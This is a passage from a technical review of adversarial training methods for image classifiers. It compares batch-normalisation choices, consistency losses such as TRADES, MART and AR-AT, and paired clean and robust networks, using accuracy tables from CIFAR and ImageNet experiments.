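| ResNet, group | 81.85% | 14.50% | 70.27% | 18.30% |
| ResNet, instance | 92.55% | 1.20% | 52.29% | 16.10% |
| Vision transformer, layer | 92.21% | 1.84% | 58.02% | 12.44% |

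For the vision transformer, the paper labels the robust branch "clean" and the other "adversarial", apparently by mistake.

The instance-normalised ResNet and the vision transformer both lost nearly all their robustness with shared parameters, although neither mixed statistics across images. This is strong evidence that the failure does not require mixed statistics. A transformer trained on clean and adversarial images together could therefore show high clean accuracy and a good PGD score (33.60% for the vision transformer here) despite having almost no robustness.

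ResNets with layer or group normalisation behaved differently. With group normalisation, sharing the parameters gave 11.6 points higher clean accuracy than separating them, but 3.8 points lower accuracy under AutoAttack. This agrees with the good result for group normalisation on ImageNet. Neither hypothesis explains why group normalisation does so much better than instance normalisation, or why layer normalisation works in a ResNet but not in a transformer.

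### Choosing a branch at test time

A network with separate normalisation layers needs a way to choose which set to use for each test image. During training this is easy, because the training program generates the adversarial images. At test time, nobody labels images as clean or adversarial, and an attacker has good reason to make a perturbed image look ordinary.

A developer who uses one branch for all inputs has to choose between two very different networks. In the CIFAR-10 experiment at 8/255, the clean branch was 12.1 points more accurate on clean images, and the adversarial branch was 46.1 points more accurate under AutoAttack. The clean branch therefore makes fewer errors overall as long as attackers perturb less than about 21% of the images, which makes it the better choice if all errors matter equally. The adversarial branch is better for a system that attackers target often, or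 where a successful attack does serious harm.

Blending the branches does not remove the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues ran each image through both branches of a ResNet-26 trained on ImageNet and took a weighted average of the logits. They measured robust accuracy at 8/255 with the cross-entropy version of PGD from AutoAttack. The clean branch alone had 69.71% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. With 90% of the weight on the adversarial branch, clean accuracy fell to 57.08% and robust accuracy rose to 6.27%.

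### Training without batch normalisation

Wang and colleagues remove batch normalisation, so they don't have to choose between shared and separate layers. Their method, NoFrost, uses a type of ResNet that keeps training stable by standardising the weights in each layer instead of the features. It gives clean and adversarial images equal weight in training, and the trained network processes all images through the same layers.

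They compared it with other ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack, two of its four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, batch normalisation | 76.06% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| Joint, shared batch normalisation | 59.28% | 13.57% | 6.23% |
| NoFrost | 74.06% | 22.45% | 9.36% |

NoFrost's clean accuracy was only 2 points below that of the undefended network, and 1 point below the 75.02% of an undefended network of its own type. It was also more robust than joint training with batch normalisation. But its accuracy under attack was still low, at 9.36%, and the full set of four attacks could lower it further.

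When Wang and colleagues trained and tested NoFrost at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, clean accuracy was 69.87% and 66.05% respectively. At 8/255 it was higher than either, although clean accuracy normally falls as the training budget grows. One possible reason is that training at 8/255 partly failed to make the network robust, as happened with the shared layers on CIFAR-10. A difference in training settings could also be responsible.

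In the same comparison, joint training with shared batch normalisation lost 16.8 points of clean accuracy, while Xie and Yuille measured a loss of less than 1 point at twice the budget. The training attacks probably explain much of the difference. Xie and Yuille pushed each image towards a random wrong class out of 999, while Wang and colleagues let the attack move towards the easiest wrong class to reach, which is a harder test for the network. Whether shared layers preserve clean accuracy therefore seems to depend on how hard the training attack is to fit.

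### Networks that adjust to the expected attack

Recent methods still use separate parameters but let the user adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy at test time. *SOLAR* (Tareen, Fan and colleagues, 2025) extends a version of Once-for-All Adversarial Training that nests networks of several widths inside one large network. Each width already had separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images, and *SOLAR* adds a separate output layer for each width. On CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy by up to 4.71 points and robust accuracy by up to 7.71. Tareen and colleagues measured robustness only with seven-step PGD, which is too weak to rule out the kind of failure that AutoAttack exposed in the shared-layer networks.

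Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, replace the two branches with a continuous setting, the expected perturbation budget. Their Threat Conditional Network takes this budget as an input, and a small side network converts it into a scale and shift for each channel. The remaining weights are shared across budgets. Each training example gets a randomly drawn budget between 0 and 8/255, with extra weight on 0.

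With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Training and setting | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.09% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial-only, 8/255 | 84.07% | 43.10% |
| Mixed budgets, no budget input | 87.59% | 39.21% |
| Threat Conditional Network, set to 0 | 93.85% | 11.68% |
| Threat Conditional Network, set to 8/255 | 87.44% | 45.16% |

If the budget input is fixed at 8/255, nobody has to choose a setting at test time, and the network still beats adversarial-only training on both clean accuracy and robustness. Ordinary training on mixed budgets gives almost the same clean accuracy, so the gain in clean accuracy probably comes from mixing budgets. The budget input seems to add robustness. Changing the input from 8/255 to 0 adds another 6.4 points of clean accuracy but leaves little protection against attacks, as does choosing the clean branch.

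The adjustment is small. The reported scale factor changes by less than 4 percentage points between the two settings in every layer, although individual channels may change more, and the shifts also change. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that affine parameters largely determine whether a network with shared filters is robust.

The method did less well on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. A WRN-28-10 had higher clean accuracy than with adversarial-only training at 8/255 (68.48% vs. 59.82%), but much lower robust accuracy at that budget (21.82% vs. 39.61%). Hou and Liu acknowledge that the network still needs to know the threat level, and leave estimating it from the input to future work.

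## Losses that pull clean and adversarial outputs together

Several widely used defences include a consistency loss, which pulls a network's outputs or internal features for a picture and its perturbed version closer together. Adding one to a fully shared ResNet-18 made it more robust but lowered its clean accuracy by almost 25 points. How far clean accuracy falls depends partly on whether the loss changes the network's response to the clean picture or to the perturbed one.

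### Adversarial logit pairing

Joint training gives a clean picture and its perturbed version the same label, but the loss contains nothing to show that the two are more alike than any other pair from that class. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a term for this:

joint loss + λ · average of ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

Here z(x) is the list of logits for the clean picture, z(x′) is the list for the perturbed one, and λ is the weight on the term that links them. Adding this term to joint training changed clean accuracy slightly, from 98.5% to 98.8% on MNIST and from 96.9% to 96.2% on SVHN. On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues reported that accuracy under attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class rose from 3.9% to 27.9%.

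The ImageNet result did not hold up. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the network under the same threat model and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) found that the method may add some robustness, especially when combined with adversarial training, but much less than its inventors had claimed.

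In the original paper, Kannan and colleagues also paired the logits of randomly chosen clean pictures, usually from different classes, and were surprised to measure high robustness on MNIST and SVHN. This result was a warning sign, because having similar logits for a 3 and a 7 gives a network no obvious reason to resist attacks. Mosbach and colleagues found that pairing clean pictures only made the attacker's search harder and gave no actual robustness.

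### TRADES and the two kinds of error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from an identity:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

Clean error is the share of unperturbed inputs that the network misclassifies. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that an attacker can push across the decision boundary within the perturbation budget. Every input that fails under attack counts toward exactly one of these errors.

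They gave an example in which the classifier with the lower clean error has the higher boundary error. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips makes no clean errors, but every input is within ε of an edge, so its boundary error and robust error are both 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has no boundary, so its boundary error is zero, and its clean error and robust error are both 50%.

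Training cannot minimise these errors directly, because a count of mistakes has no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues therefore derived a smooth upper bound for two classes and proved that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every data distribution. The bound transforms the clean loss, but they left out this transformation in training for simplicity, so the theorem motivates the method but does not guarantee its results.

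The method is called TRADES. With more than two classes, its loss is usually written as

−log p_y(x) + β · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities for the clean picture. The first term is the ordinary clean loss. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_i(x) · log( p_i(x) / p_i(x′) ), which is zero when the two lists are equal and grows as they separate. TRADES also changes the training attack, which looks for the perturbation that raises this divergence most. The original paper used a constant λ that works in the opposite direction to β, so a large λ favours clean accuracy and a large β favours robustness.

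Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a clean picture of a cat and 0.6 on the perturbed one, and the remaining probability goes to "dog" in both cases. The clean loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23, so the total loss at β = 6 is 1.46. The total falls to 0.11 if training raises the adversarial probability to 0.9, but it also falls, to 0.51, if training instead lowers the clean probability to 0.6. Because the correct label appears only in the clean loss, a network can reduce its total loss considerably at a high β by becoming less confident on clean pictures.

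### The effect of β

Ye and colleagues used TRADES as a baseline for ExGrad in October 2026. They trained a WRN-28-4 on CIFAR-10 three times at each value of β. The error columns below are calculated from the two accuracies.

| β | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Clean error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.94% | 47.51% | 15.06% | 37.43% |
| 6 | 84.21% | 49.53% | 15.79% | 34.68% |
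| 9 | 82.40% | 49.88% | 17.60% | 32.52% |

Raising β from 3 to 6 reduced boundary error by 2.8 points and increased clean error by 0.7 points, although the 0.7-point figure is uncertain because clean accuracy at β = 3 varied so much between runs. Raising β from 6 to 9 reduced boundary error by another 2.2 points but increased clean error by 1.8 points. Robust accuracy gained only 0.35 points from the second increase, because the added clean error offset most of the reduction in boundary error.

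At β = 6, TRADES had slightly higher clean and AutoAttack accuracy than the adversarial-only baseline, but its PGD-20 accuracy was about 1 point lower.

### MART

If a network misclassifies a clean picture, the divergence term in TRADES still pulls the adversarial output towards the clean one, and so towards a wrong answer. MART, a method from 2020, treats misclassified pictures differently. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives its loss as

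BCE( p(x′), y ) + γ · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

Boosted cross-entropy (BCE) is the usual cross-entropy loss plus a penalty that grows with the probability the model gives to the most likely wrong class. MART computes BCE on the perturbed image, comparing the correct label with the adversarial output, and its loss has no separate classification term for clean images.

The factor 1 − p_y(x) gives the consistency term more weight on clean pictures for which the network assigns the correct class a low probability. With γ at its usual value of 6, the weight is 0.6 when that probability is 0.9 and 4.8 when it is 0.2.

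Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, and Wang and colleagues, in *Robust Alignment*, each trained both methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

| Method | Clean, Waseda | AutoAttack, Waseda | Clean, Wang | AutoAttack, Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial-only | 83.77% | 42.42% | 82.92% | 46.74% |
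| TRADES | 81.25% | 48.54% | 79.67% | 47.62% |
| MART | 82.15% | 47.83% | 77.93% | 46.70% |

Both consistency methods had lower clean accuracy than adversarial-only training in both studies, whereas TRADES at β = 6 did not in the WRN-28-4 experiment. MART had higher clean accuracy than TRADES in one study and lower in the other. MART's clean accuracy differed by 4.2 points between the studies, more than the gap between MART and TRADES in either study, so details of the training schedule matter at least as much as the choice between these losses.

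### The two halves of a consistency loss

Consider a symmetric consistency loss on a single feature, (a − c)², where c is its value for the clean picture and a its value for the adversarial one. The loss has two parts, which a stop-gradient can separate:

- Hold c constant and move a. The adversarial feature approaches the clean one.
- Hold a constant and move c. The clean feature approaches the adversarial one.

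Waseda and colleagues call the first effect "purification" and the second "corruption".

When c = 1.0 and a = 0.2, the gradient with respect to a is 2(a − c) = −1.6, so one gradient step of size 0.1 raises a by 0.16. The gradient with respect to c is +1.6, so the same step lowers c by 0.16.

| What moves | Clean feature after one step | Adversarial feature after one step | Where they meet after many steps |
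|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial feature only | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| Clean feature only | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.6 |

All three versions eventually bring the consistency loss to zero. Suppose the classifier gives the correct answer when the feature is above 0.5. If only the adversarial feature moves, both pictures are classified correctly, and if only the clean feature moves, both are misclassified. If both features move, both pictures are classified correctly, but the clean picture is now 0.1 from the boundary instead of 0.5, and other pictures like it may be misclassified.

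Real training adjusts weights, and the same weights produce both features. Take a network with one weight w = 1, a clean input of 1 and a perturbation of −0.8, which again gives features of 1 and 0.2. A step on the first half raises w to 1.032. The adversarial feature rises to 0.206, but the clean feature rises more, so the gap widens from 0.80 to 0.83. A step on the second half lowers w to 0.84, which shrinks both features and narrows the gap to 0.67. Much of the loss's effect in making the two features similar therefore comes from the second half, which here weakens a feature that the classifier needs. A network with many weights can narrow the gap in other ways, such as relying less on the pixels that the attacker can exploit.

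Mi, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Topology-preserving Adversarial Training for Alleviating Natural Accuracy Degradation* that pulling clean and adversarial features together moves clean pictures away from others of their class. To test this, they trained networks with TRADES on CIFAR-100, with β from 1 to 6, and labelled test pictures by a vote among the training pictures with the most similar features. The vote became less accurate as β rose. This fits their argument but does not isolate the cause of the lost clean accuracy, because the score is itself a kind of classification accuracy and covers adversarial pictures as well as clean ones.

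### Stop-gradient, predictor and separate normalisation

Waseda and colleagues built a defence, AR-AT, that keeps only the half of the loss that moves adversarial features. They started from joint training with a symmetric consistency loss on the features and added three changes:

1. A stop-gradient on the clean features, so that the consistency loss can no longer move them towards the adversarial ones.
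2. A predictor, a small two-layer network that transforms the adversarial features before the loss compares them with the clean ones. The attack produces different perturbations as the weights change, and the predictor is meant to absorb some of that variation.
3. Separate batch normalisation layers for clean and adversarial pictures during training. At test time every picture goes through the adversarial layers, so nobody has to choose a branch.

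Their explanation for the first change is gradient conflict, in this case between the consistency loss and the combined classification loss on clean and adversarial pictures. They measured the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is negative when they conflict. The results for ResNet-18, without the predictor, were:

| Stop-gradient | Separate layers | Gradient similarity, CIFAR-10 | Clean, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | Clean, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
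|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.06 | 82.93% | 46.50% | 60.23% | 19.66% |
| Yes | No | 0.68 | 82.47% | 45.21% | 61.55% | 20.15% |
| No | Yes | 0.14 | 84.35% | 47.96% | 62.41% | 22.45% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.59 | 85.51% | 49.30% | 67.04% | 22.25% |

On CIFAR-10, the stop-gradient alone raised the similarity from 0.06 to 0.68, but clean and robust accuracy both fell, so removing the conflict was not enough to improve the network. Separate layers alone improved both accuracies, although the similarity stayed low. With a WRN-34-10, they raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41.17% to 47.31% while the similarity fell from 0.03 to 0.01.

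Waseda and colleagues found that the stop-gradient increased the distance between clean and adversarial features, as it did in the one-weight example. They think this made the shared normalisation layers fit clean and adversarial images less well, which would explain why the stop-gradient helped once each kind had its own layers. With separate layers, it raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 4.6 points and left AutoAttack accuracy almost unchanged. The affine parameters were separate too, so these results do not show that mixed statistics were the problem.

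The evidence for conflict under the symmetric loss is also mixed. Waseda and colleagues report that its gradients conflicted with those of the classification loss on more than 40% of the network's parameters, but two unrelated gradients would conflict on about half of them by chance. Training with each half of the symmetric loss separately was more informative. The half that moves clean features conflicted strongly with classification, and the other half did not.

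Adding the predictor raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 again, to 86.29% in one of the paper's tables and 87.23% in another. The full method also applies the loss at several late layers and shifts weight from clean to adversarial images as clean training accuracy rises. With ResNet-18, it averaged 87.82% clean accuracy and 49.02% under AutoAttack over five runs, compared with 81.25% and 48.54% for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was 12.8 points higher than that of TRADES, with nearly equal robustness. With a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 6.6 points higher than that of TRADES on clean images but 1 point lower under AutoAttack.

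Making clean and adversarial features as similar as possible did not give the best accuracy. The symmetric loss produced a cosine similarity of 0.9985 between them, compared with 0.9693 for TRADES and 0.9450 for AR-AT, but it was less accurate than AR-AT on both clean and adversarial images.

The same changes also worked on output probabilities. Waseda and colleagues modified TRADES with a stop-gradient and separate layers, and also added an adversarial classification loss:

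| Version | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 81.25% | 48.54% |
| Modified TRADES | 85.62% | 48.58% |
| Modified, without the stop-gradient | 82.13% | 48.97% |
| Modified, without separate layers | 80.90% | 49.93% |

The gain in clean accuracy depended on both the stop-gradient and the separate layers. Removing either one lowered clean accuracy by more than 3 points and slightly improved robustness. The modified version performed about as well as LBGAT, which takes its clean targets from a second network.

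AR-AT depends on batch normalisation, and Waseda and colleagues acknowledge that it may not carry over directly to transformers.

### Weaker perturbations near the boundary

A consistency loss applies to every picture, including those close to the decision boundary. Researchers disagree about how to train on such pictures. The methods GAIRAT and MAIL give them more weight, while others, including Ding and colleagues' MMA training, reduce their perturbations.

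In an experiment published in April 2026, Wang and colleagues cut the perturbations on these pictures to 0.8/255, which improved clean accuracy and barely changed robustness. They conclude that full perturbations on these pictures contain no pattern that the network can apply to new pictures, and only make the boundary more complicated. The network may also be unable to learn to resist a full attack on these pictures, in which case training against such an attack would lower clean accuracy without adding protection.

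Their method, RAAT, builds this into training. For each picture that the network labels correctly, RAAT first tries an attack with a tenth of the perturbation budget. If the attack changes the network's label, the network trains on that weakly perturbed version. Otherwise, it trains on a version perturbed with the full budget.

### The interpolation loss

RAAT also includes a consistency loss, which is meant to make the features change in proportion to the perturbation, provided that the label stays the same. Half of a perturbation should then produce half of its effect on the features. Wang and colleagues call this robust alignment. TRADES and AR-AT are instead designed to keep the output or features the same under attack.

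They approach it with a loss based on blended pictures:

1. Make two versions of a training picture, A and B, by random cropping and flipping.
2. Attack each one to get A′ and B′.
3. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1, and blend the attacked versions pixel by pixel into m · A′ + (1 − m) · B′.
4. Penalise the difference between the network's output for the blend and the same blend of its clean outputs, m · p(A) + (1 − m) · p(B).

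If m is 0.3 and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on A and 0.7 on B, the target for the blend is 0.3 · 0.9 + 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.76. RAAT applies this loss only to pictures that the network classifies correctly without an attack.

Wang and colleagues proved that, as the perturbation budget shrinks to zero, the loss penalises the second and higher derivatives of the network's output. It therefore penalises an output that bends sharply between two pictures, but not one that changes at a constant rate. The theorem is less informative for a budget of 8/255, where the perturbations are not negligible.

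The loss has no stop-gradient on the clean outputs, so it can still move them towards the adversarial ones. The method may limit the harm to clean accuracy by leaving out misclassified images and using a weight of 1, compared with the usual 6 for TRADES.

### Results for RAAT

Wang and colleagues compared RAAT with several baselines, including Cons-AT, the method from *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*. Cons-AT attacks two augmented versions of a picture and matches the two adversarial outputs to each other, so its consistency term does not use the clean output. RAAT++ combines RAAT with the losses from MART. The results for ResNet-18 at 8/255 are averages of three runs:

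| Method | Clean, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | Clean, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial-only | 82.92% | 46.74% | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% | 58.53% | 25.39% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 58.53% | 25.65% |
| MART | 77.93% | 46.70% | 49.83% | 25.00% |
| RAAT++ | 79.70% | 47.50% | 53.12% | 25.32% |

On CIFAR-10, RAAT improved on adversarial-only training by 0.8 points in clean accuracy and 1.2 points in AutoAttack accuracy. Its lead over Cons-AT was under 0.3 points on both, about the size of the variation between runs. With a WRN-28-10, RAAT's clean accuracy was almost the same as with adversarial-only training (87.54% against 87.49%), while its AutoAttack accuracy was 0.8 points higher.

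Wang and colleagues also added RAAT to ReBAT, a strong existing method that averages the network's weights over the course of training. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.09% to 82.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. In their ablations, the weaker perturbations and the interpolation loss each improved both accuracies.

These gains in clean accuracy are much smaller than those of AR-AT, which Wang and colleagues did not include in their comparisons. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, AR-AT's published clean accuracy is about 4 points higher than RAAT's and its AutoAttack accuracy is about 1 point higher, although the two teams trained under different conditions. AR-AT's clean accuracy is still about 6 to 7 points below that of undefended ResNet-18 networks on the same dataset.

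## Clean and robust networks that teach each other

AR-AT uses a stop-gradient to make teaching one-way within a single network. Other methods train a separate network for each objective and link the two through their outputs or weights. After training, only the robust network (or the average of the two) classifies images, so its clean accuracy is what matters.

### Adversarial Concurrent Training

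Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz (2020), in *Adversarial Concurrent Training*, trained a clean network F and a robust network G at the same time. Each learns partly from the labels and partly from the other's output probabilities:

loss for G = (1 − α) · CE( G(x′), y ) + α · KL( F(x) ‖ G(x′) )

loss for F = (1 − α) · CE( F(x), y ) + α · KL( G(x′) ‖ F(x) )

CE is the cross-entropy loss. Here α is the weight on matching the other network, not the weight on clean pictures. Each loss updates only its own network.

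The method, known as ACT, also changes the training attack to search for the perturbation that raises G's whole loss, including the divergence from F. Suppose F gives a clean picture of a cat probabilities of 0.60 for "cat", 0.35 for "dog" and 0.05 for "truck". One perturbation changes G's probabilities to 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05, and another changes them to 0.40, 0.05 and 0.55. The label loss is the same for both because the probability of "cat" is 0.40 in each case. The divergence from F is 0.09 for the first and 0.80 for the second, so the attack selects the second. Training then reduces that divergence.

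Arani and colleagues varied α with two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10:

| α | Clean network, clean accuracy | Robust network, clean accuracy | Robust network, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.29% | 85.94% | 48.93% |
| 0.5 | 94.88% | 86.33% | 50.62% |
| 0.7 | 94.42% | 86.24% | 51.37% |
| 0.9 | 90.12% | 84.87% | 55.12% |
| 1.0 | 10.00% | 10.00% | 0.00% |

Putting more weight on matching mostly improved robustness. The robust network's clean accuracy hardly changed up to α = 0.7 and then fell slightly. The clean network lost about 5 points between α = 0.1 and 0.9, while its robust accuracy reached 10.85% without any training on adversarial pictures. At α = 1, neither network learns from labels. They can then agree perfectly by giving every picture the same output, and the accuracy of both fell to chance.

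For their main comparison on the two CIFAR datasets, Arani and colleagues set α to 0.9 and attacked with up to 1,000 PGD steps:

| Network and dataset | Clean, adversarial-only | Clean, ACT | PGD-1000, adversarial-only | PGD-1000, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.11% | 84.33% | 47.51% | 53.62% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 58.36% | 61.56% | 23.02% | 29.71% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.26% | 87.58% | 46.77% | 50.44% |
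| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 60.77% | 60.72% | 23.46% | 27.26% |

Robust accuracy rose by about 4 to 7 points, but clean accuracy rose clearly in only one of the four settings. On ImageNet, with α at 0.5 and a small perturbation budget of 2/255, clean accuracy rose from 65.70% to 68.20%, and accuracy under a 100-step attack rose from 42.36% to 44.29%.

The team did not run AutoAttack, which might find more errors than PGD. But its model's accuracy under PGD fell to 5.74% when the budget rose to 25/255, whereas CA-AT's barely moved at 32/255. PGD therefore still had a useful gradient to follow on the team's model.

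### Learning the outputs of a clean network

Cui, Liu and colleagues, in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, gave the robust network no labels at all. Their 2021 method, LBGAT, trains it to reproduce the logits of a clean network:

loss = MSE( R(x′), C(x) ) + β · CE( C(x), y )

R(x′) contains the robust network's logits for the perturbed picture, C(x) contains the clean network's logits for the original, and MSE is the mean squared difference. Cui and colleagues set β to 1.

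They argue that this also protects clean accuracy, because lowering the worst-case loss limits the loss on the clean image, as it does in adversarial-only training.

LBGAT's matching loss updates the clean network as well as the robust one, moving the clean network towards outputs that the robust network can reproduce. In a simpler version, BGAT, the clean network finishes training first and then stays fixed.

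The robust network in the main experiments was a WRN-34-10, and the clean one was a much smaller ResNet-18. The last row adds the TRADES consistency term to the robust network's loss.

| Method | Clean, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | Clean, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.64% | 56.50% | 26.87% |
| LBGAT | 88.22% | 52.86% | 70.03% | 27.05% |
| LBGAT with consistency term | 81.98% | 53.14% | 60.43% | 29.34% |

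LBGAT was 3.3 points more accurate than TRADES on clean CIFAR-10 images and 13.5 points more accurate on clean CIFAR-100 images, with almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack. An undefended WRN-34-10 was still more accurate than LBGAT on clean images, by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.7 points on CIFAR-100. The consistency term removed most or all of the gain in clean accuracy.

Two ablations help explain the result. When Cui and colleagues added a label loss for the robust network, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed about the same and PGD accuracy fell by 2 points, so the clean network's logits seem to be a good substitute for labels. When they had both networks share convolutional filters but keep separate normalisation layers, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 70.03% to 64.89% and AutoAttack accuracy fell from 27.05% to 24.02%. This suggests that sharing weights does some harm that separate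 normalisation cannot repair, but the comparison is not exact because sharing also changes the size of the clean network.

### Robust networks as peers

Both networks can also train on adversarial pictures. In *Mutual Adversarial Training* (MAT; Liu, Lau and colleagues, 2021), each network generates adversarial pictures against itself. It learns the correct labels for these pictures and matches its outputs on them to its peer's outputs on the clean originals. The networks share their output probabilities but not their adversarial pictures.

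Liu and colleagues wanted more robustness, and clean accuracy usually fell. These are the results for the first of the two peers; the second was similar:

| Network and dataset | Clean, adversarial-only | Clean, MAT | PGD-100, adversarial-only | PGD-100, MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84.21% | 81.22% | 49.52% | 57.17% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 57.16% | 56.06% | 24.71% | 31.99% |
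| WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 86.50% | 85.00% | 50.72% | 59.02% |
| WRN-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 60.76% | 62.28% | 25.74% | 33.63% |

The loss function may be one reason for the fall, because nothing in it compares a network's clean output with the label. As Liu and colleagues write the algorithm, each network's clean output also moves towards its peer's adversarial output, an effect that Waseda and colleagues call corruption.

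PGD probably overstates MAT's gain in robustness. MAT's lead with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was 7.7 points under PGD but 2.1 under the Carlini-Wagner attack. MAT also uses the boosted cross-entropy loss from MART, so some of its lead over ordinary adversarial training may come from that loss.

The paper appears to have a copying error in its comparison with ACT. Its ACT figures for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 are the ones that Arani and colleagues reported for the larger WRN-28-10. With the correct figures, the first MAT network leads ACT by 1.5 points under PGD-20 instead of 3.9, and ACT leads by 5.5 points on clean images.

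Clean accuracy did rise in a version of MAT for several types of attack. Three specialist networks each trained against perturbations limited by one norm (ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1), and a fourth network learned from all three. The fourth scored 84.2% to 86.0% on clean CIFAR-10 images, 1.4 to 3.5 points above single networks trained on the same mix of attacks. The single networks came from another team, so differences in training details may explain part of the gap.

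Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2023) noticed that networks trained by different methods fail on different pictures, so in *CAT* they had peer networks exchange adversarial pictures as well. In their main version, one network trains with TRADES and the other with adversarial logit pairing. Each also labels the other's adversarial pictures, and a stop-gradient keeps those labels fixed as targets. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the two networks reached 83.91% and 84.75% clean accuracy, compared with 83.17% for TRADES alone and 83.85% for logit pairing alone. Both had AutoAttack accuracy of about 51%, roughly 2 points more than either method alone.

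Some of that benefit may come from reduced overfitting. Adversarial-only training lost 6 points of AutoAttack accuracy between the best and the last saved version, while the collaborating networks lost less than 2.

### Generalist and averaged weights

Generalist, first published in 2023, links its networks through their weights instead of their outputs. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, extended it to more than two networks, which they call base learners. All have the same architecture. With one clean and one adversarial learner, training works as follows:

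1. For each batch, the adversarial learner takes a step on perturbed pictures and the clean learner takes a step on the originals. Each can have its own optimiser and learning rate.
2. A third set of weights, the global learner, moves slightly towards a mix of the two: θ_g ← 0.999 · θ_g + 0.001 · ( γ · θ_adv + (1 − γ) · θ_clean ).
3. After the first 75 of 120 passes through the data, both learners restart from θ_g at regular intervals, by default every five passes.

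The final classifier is θ_g, which is no larger than an ordinary network. The mixing weight γ changes during training. In tests with a third learner for ℓ2 attacks, the best schedule gave the ℓ∞ learner all the weight until the last stage and then reduced its weight to zero. Restarting the learners after every pass lowered clean accuracy, apparently because they had too little time to specialise.

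Wang and colleagues give a bound on the global learner's expected loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for any fixed set of weights θ,

loss(θ_g) ≤ loss(θ) + R_T / T + 2 · √( (2/T) · log(1/δ) )

T is the number of training steps. The regret, R_T, adds up how much worse each learner did at each step than the best weights for its own task, averaged over the learners. For 10,000 steps and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.05. If each learner does well at its own task, the bound implies that their average does nearly as well as any single network.

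The theorem assumes convex losses, which neural networks do not have. Even with convex losses, it appears to need a further condition. For example, a network might have one weight w, a clean loss of 0.1 · w² and an adversarial loss of 0.9 · (w − 1)². The clean learner settles at 0 and the adversarial learner at 1, both with no regret. Their equal average, w = 0.5, has a mean loss of 0.125. Joint training that counts both losses equally would reach w = 0.9, where the mean loss is 0.045. Averaging works well here only if γ suits the two losses, so the theorem doesn't prove that separate learners beat joint training.

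The measured results are more favourable. On CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Training | Clean, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack, ResNet-18 | Clean, WRN-32-10 | AutoAttack, WRN-32-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial-only | 84.32% | 44.37% | 87.32% | 46.11% |
| Joint, equal weights | 87.34% | 40.06% | 89.27% | 44.81% |
| Generalist, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 learners | 86.94% | 46.24% | 88.10% | 53.29% |
| Generalist, clean and ℓ∞ learners | 89.09% | 46.07% | 91.03% | 52.91% |

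With a clean learner, Generalist beat joint training on both clean and robust accuracy. In *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, Zhou and Pei (2025) report similar figures for Generalist with ResNet-18, with 88.10% clean accuracy and 45.99% under AutoAttack. The gains on ImageNet were smaller. With perturbations of up to 4/255, a ResNet-50 gained 1.5 points of clean accuracy and 0.9 points under AutoAttack over adversarial-only training.

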